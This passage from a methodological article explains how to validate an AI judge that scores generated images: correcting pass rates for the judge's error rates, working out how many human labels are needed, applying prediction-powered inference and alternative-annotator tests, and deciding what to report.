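- *q*₀, the share of bad images that the judge fails, known as its *specificity*

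Here, "good" means that people would pass the image. If θ is the true share of good images, the judge passes *q*₁ of the good ones and 1 − *q*₀ of the bad ones, so

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

Solving for θ gives the corrected pass rate:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Suppose the judge passes 80 percent of an assistant's images. In the sample that people rated, it passed 95 percent of the good images and failed 60 percent of the bad ones. The corrected estimate of the share of good images is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40/0.55, or about 73 percent.

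The raw pass rate is too high here because the judge passes 40 percent of the bad images. It would be too low for an assistant that makes very few bad images, because the judge passes only 95 percent of the good ones. The raw and corrected rates are equal when about 89 percent of the images are good. The judge therefore makes assistants look more alike than they are. An assistant with 50 percent good images would get a raw pass rate of 67.5 percent, so a true lead of 23 points over it would look like a lead of 12.5.

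The formula can give a badly wrong rate if the developer doesn't account for how they chose the sample. Suppose people rate 100 images that the judge passed and 100 that it failed, although it passes 80 percent of all images. Failed images then make up half the sample but only 20 percent of images in ordinary use. Without weighting, the judge would appear to pass only 83 percent of good images and fail 86 percent of bad ones, and the formula would give a corrected rate of 96 percent. Weighting the passed group by 80 percent and the failed group by 20 percent gives the right rate.

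A scale with more than two scores needs more human ratings. Lee and colleagues extend the formula to several categories, but the developer must then estimate how often each true score receives each judged score. A scale from 1 to 5 has 25 such rates, and some will depend on only a few images. In their simulation with six categories and 200 labelled items, the correction brought the estimates closer to the truth on average but made them vary more from one run to the next. Merging the scores into pass and fail is often more practical.

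### How many human labels to collect

The corrected rate is uncertain because the judge's error rates come from a limited sample. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²,

where *n* is the number of images that only the judge scored, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good images in the sample that people rated. More judge scores reduce only the first term. The denominator matters most for weak judges. If a judge passed good and bad images equally often, it would be zero, and no number of labels would help.

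Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, combines a small labelled sample with a judge's scores for a large unlabelled one, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains. In its simplest form, it corrects the judge's average by the average difference between people and the judge:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all images + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate, both on the labelled images).

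If people pass 73 percent of the labelled images and the judge passes 80 percent, the developer subtracts 7 points from the judge's overall pass rate.

The developer could also ignore the judge and simply report people's pass rate on the labelled images. For the judge in the example, with ten thousand judged images and a random sample for people to rate, the approximate 95 percent margins of error are:

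| Images rated by people | Lee and colleagues' correction | People's ratings alone | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±11.4 points | ±8.7 | ±7.4 |
| 200 | ±8.1 | ±6.2 | ±5.2 |
| 400 | ±5.8 | ±4.4 | ±3.8 |
| 1,000 | ±3.8 | ±2.8 | ±2.4 |

With 200 human ratings, the corrected pass rate could be anywhere from about 65 to 81 percent. The developer would get a more precise estimate from those 200 ratings alone, without the ten thousand judge scores. Prediction-powered inference does gain precision from the judge scores, but it reduces the number of human ratings needed by only about 30 percent.

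With a better judge, one that passed 95 percent of good images and failed 90 percent of bad ones, the corrected rate would have a margin of about ±4.1 points with 200 labels, compared with ±6.2 for human ratings alone. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85 percent before the correction can improve on human ratings alone. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

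Judges still agree only modestly with people on such comparisons. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences on 68 percent of about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers. To address this, the paper trains a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people, so that the estimate relies on the judge only where agreement is likely.

### When the images change

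The less precise correction still works when the share of good images changes. Suppose the developer collected labels for the assistant in the example and then tests a worse assistant, only 50 percent of whose images are good. The judge passes 67.5 percent of them. The formula gives (0.675 + 0.60 − 1)/0.55, or 50 percent, which is the true share. Subtracting 7 points, as prediction-powered inference would with the old labels, gives about 60 percent.

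But the formula assumes that the judge's error rates on good and bad images are the same for both assistants, which is doubtful for generated images. If one assistant's bad cards contain obvious mistakes and the other's contain subtle ones, such as a small puppy under a table, the judge will reject more of the first assistant's bad cards. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that factors such as style could have this effect and suggest estimating the error rates separately for different groups. It is safest to collect new human labels for every assistant in the comparison, and with those labels, prediction-powered inference is usually a better choice than the formula.

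Before collecting ratings, developers also need to decide how they will choose which images to have rated. Most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that this choice doesn't depend on earlier ratings, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* points out. A developer who keeps requesting ratings for whichever assistant seems to be behind needs a method that doesn't make this assumption.

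### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

A correlation or a kappa doesn't show whether a judge is good enough to replace a person. Calderon and colleagues designed the *alternative annotator test* to answer that question. It works like this:

1. At least three people rate the same images, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the judge rates them too.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, for each image, whether the judge or that person is closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
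3. A statistical test determines whether the judge does at least nearly as well as the person. The allowance for "nearly" is 10 to 20 percentage points, because a judge costs less than a person.
4. The researcher repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose three people rate the puppy card 2, 1 and 5, and the judge rates it 2. When the researcher leaves out the person who gave a 5, the judge's rating is much closer to the other two than that person's is. A judge therefore doesn't score worse on this test for disagreeing with a rater whom the others also disagree with.

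Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets, mostly text. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompt, but none passed on all of them.

The test requires the same people to rate many of the same images, which is often impractical. AltRA-Test, by some of the same authors, avoids this requirement. For each image, it draws three human ratings at random and replaces one with the judge's. It then compares agreement in the groups that include the judge with agreement in the all-human groups, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. By default, the judge passes if the test shows that replacing a person with the judge increases disagreement by less than 10 percent.

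Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 judges and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35 percent. The share rose to 47 percent when each judge used its best prompt for each dataset, though trying several prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most successful judge, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. About 100 items were often enough. In simulations, a judge that was truly better than the human raters passed 88 percent of the time with 100 items and 98 percent with 200.

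The test is stricter when human raters agree more with each other. On Flickr8k-Expert, a set of ratings of image captions, human agreement was 0.87. Disagreement was therefore 0.13, and a judge could lower agreement by only a tenth of that, 0.013, and still pass. The best judge lowered it by about 0.02, so none passed.

The test is too easy to pass when human agreement is low, which is a problem for generated images and speech. People's agreement was only 0.12 on a set of preferences between generated images and 0.01 on a set of preferences between spoken clips. If a judge that answers at random replaces one of three people, only one of the three pairs of raters still has any real agreement, so an agreement of 0.12 falls to about 0.04. This loss of 0.08 is within the 0.088 that the test allows. The sample also has to provide strong evidence that the loss is within the limit, and random judges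 in Omar and colleagues' simulations passed only when human agreement was below 0.1. They recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

The older test has the opposite weakness, since noisy raters make it harder to pass. With either test, a developer who finds that raters barely agree should improve the instructions or ask more specific questions before testing a judge.

### When raters have good reasons to disagree

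Better instructions won't remove every disagreement. If raters have to choose one score for a card that fits only one reading of an ambiguous request, half may give it a 5 and half a 2, and a judge that gives it a 5 will seem wrong half the time. If they can mark every score they consider reasonable, most may mark both. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* finds that the way researchers collect ratings can distort the validation of a judge for similar reasons.

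For pass rates, the developer can score each image by the share of raters who passed it instead of by majority verdict. An image that three of five raters pass then counts as 0.6, and the average score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater would pass a randomly chosen image. Prediction-powered inference can estimate this average too, because it isn't limited to pass-or-fail scores.

Groups of raters sometimes disagree with each other. Raters who are afraid of dogs themselves might fail the puppy card, while most others pass it. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, judges that followed the larger of two groups usually passed the test even though they ignored the smaller group's view. If the smaller group matters, the developer can run the test within each group, but every image then needs at least three raters from each. A second variant of the test fails any judge whose ratings are much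 more uniform than people's, because such a judge hides real differences of opinion.

### What to report and when a judge can stand in

A paper that relies on a judge's scores for fit should report:

- the judge's exact version, prompt and scale, and how much of the conversation it received
- how the researchers chose the images for human rating, how many there were, and from which assistants and turns
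- how many people rated each image, what they saw, and whether the judge's scores were hidden from them
- how well people agreed with one another and how well the judge agreed with them, on the same measure
- the results for each assistant and for early and late turns, with confidence intervals
- the raw and corrected pass rates, if the paper reports a pass rate

Separate results for each assistant are the easiest of these to leave out, but they are among the most informative. Without them, readers of Park and colleagues' study would not have known how much the judge's accuracy depended on the generator.

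A judge can reasonably replace human raters if it agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another on the same task and the same kind of images, provided that the raters agree well enough to make this a useful standard. The difference that the developer wants to measure must also be larger than the uncertainty that remains after correction. A judge with a margin of error of ±5 points can show that one assistant's pass rate is 20 points higher than another's, but not that a small update raised an assistant's pass rate by 2 points.

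How much validation a judge needs depends on how its scores will be used. A developer who uses a judge to find a few hundred suspicious cards for people to inspect doesn't need accurate pass rates, though it's still worth checking a random sample of the other cards for problems the judge missed. A published ranking of assistants needs the full validation. If a single bad image could do serious harm, a person should make the final decision however high the average agreement is, because a judge can match people on 95 percent of images and still pass a harmful one.

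The validation also becomes out of date when the judge or the image generator changes. A new version of the judge may score the same outputs differently, as Sunkavalli found with essays, and a new image generator can introduce mistakes that the judge has never had to detect. After any such change, the developer can rate a new sample of about 100 images, and rate more if the results have changed.
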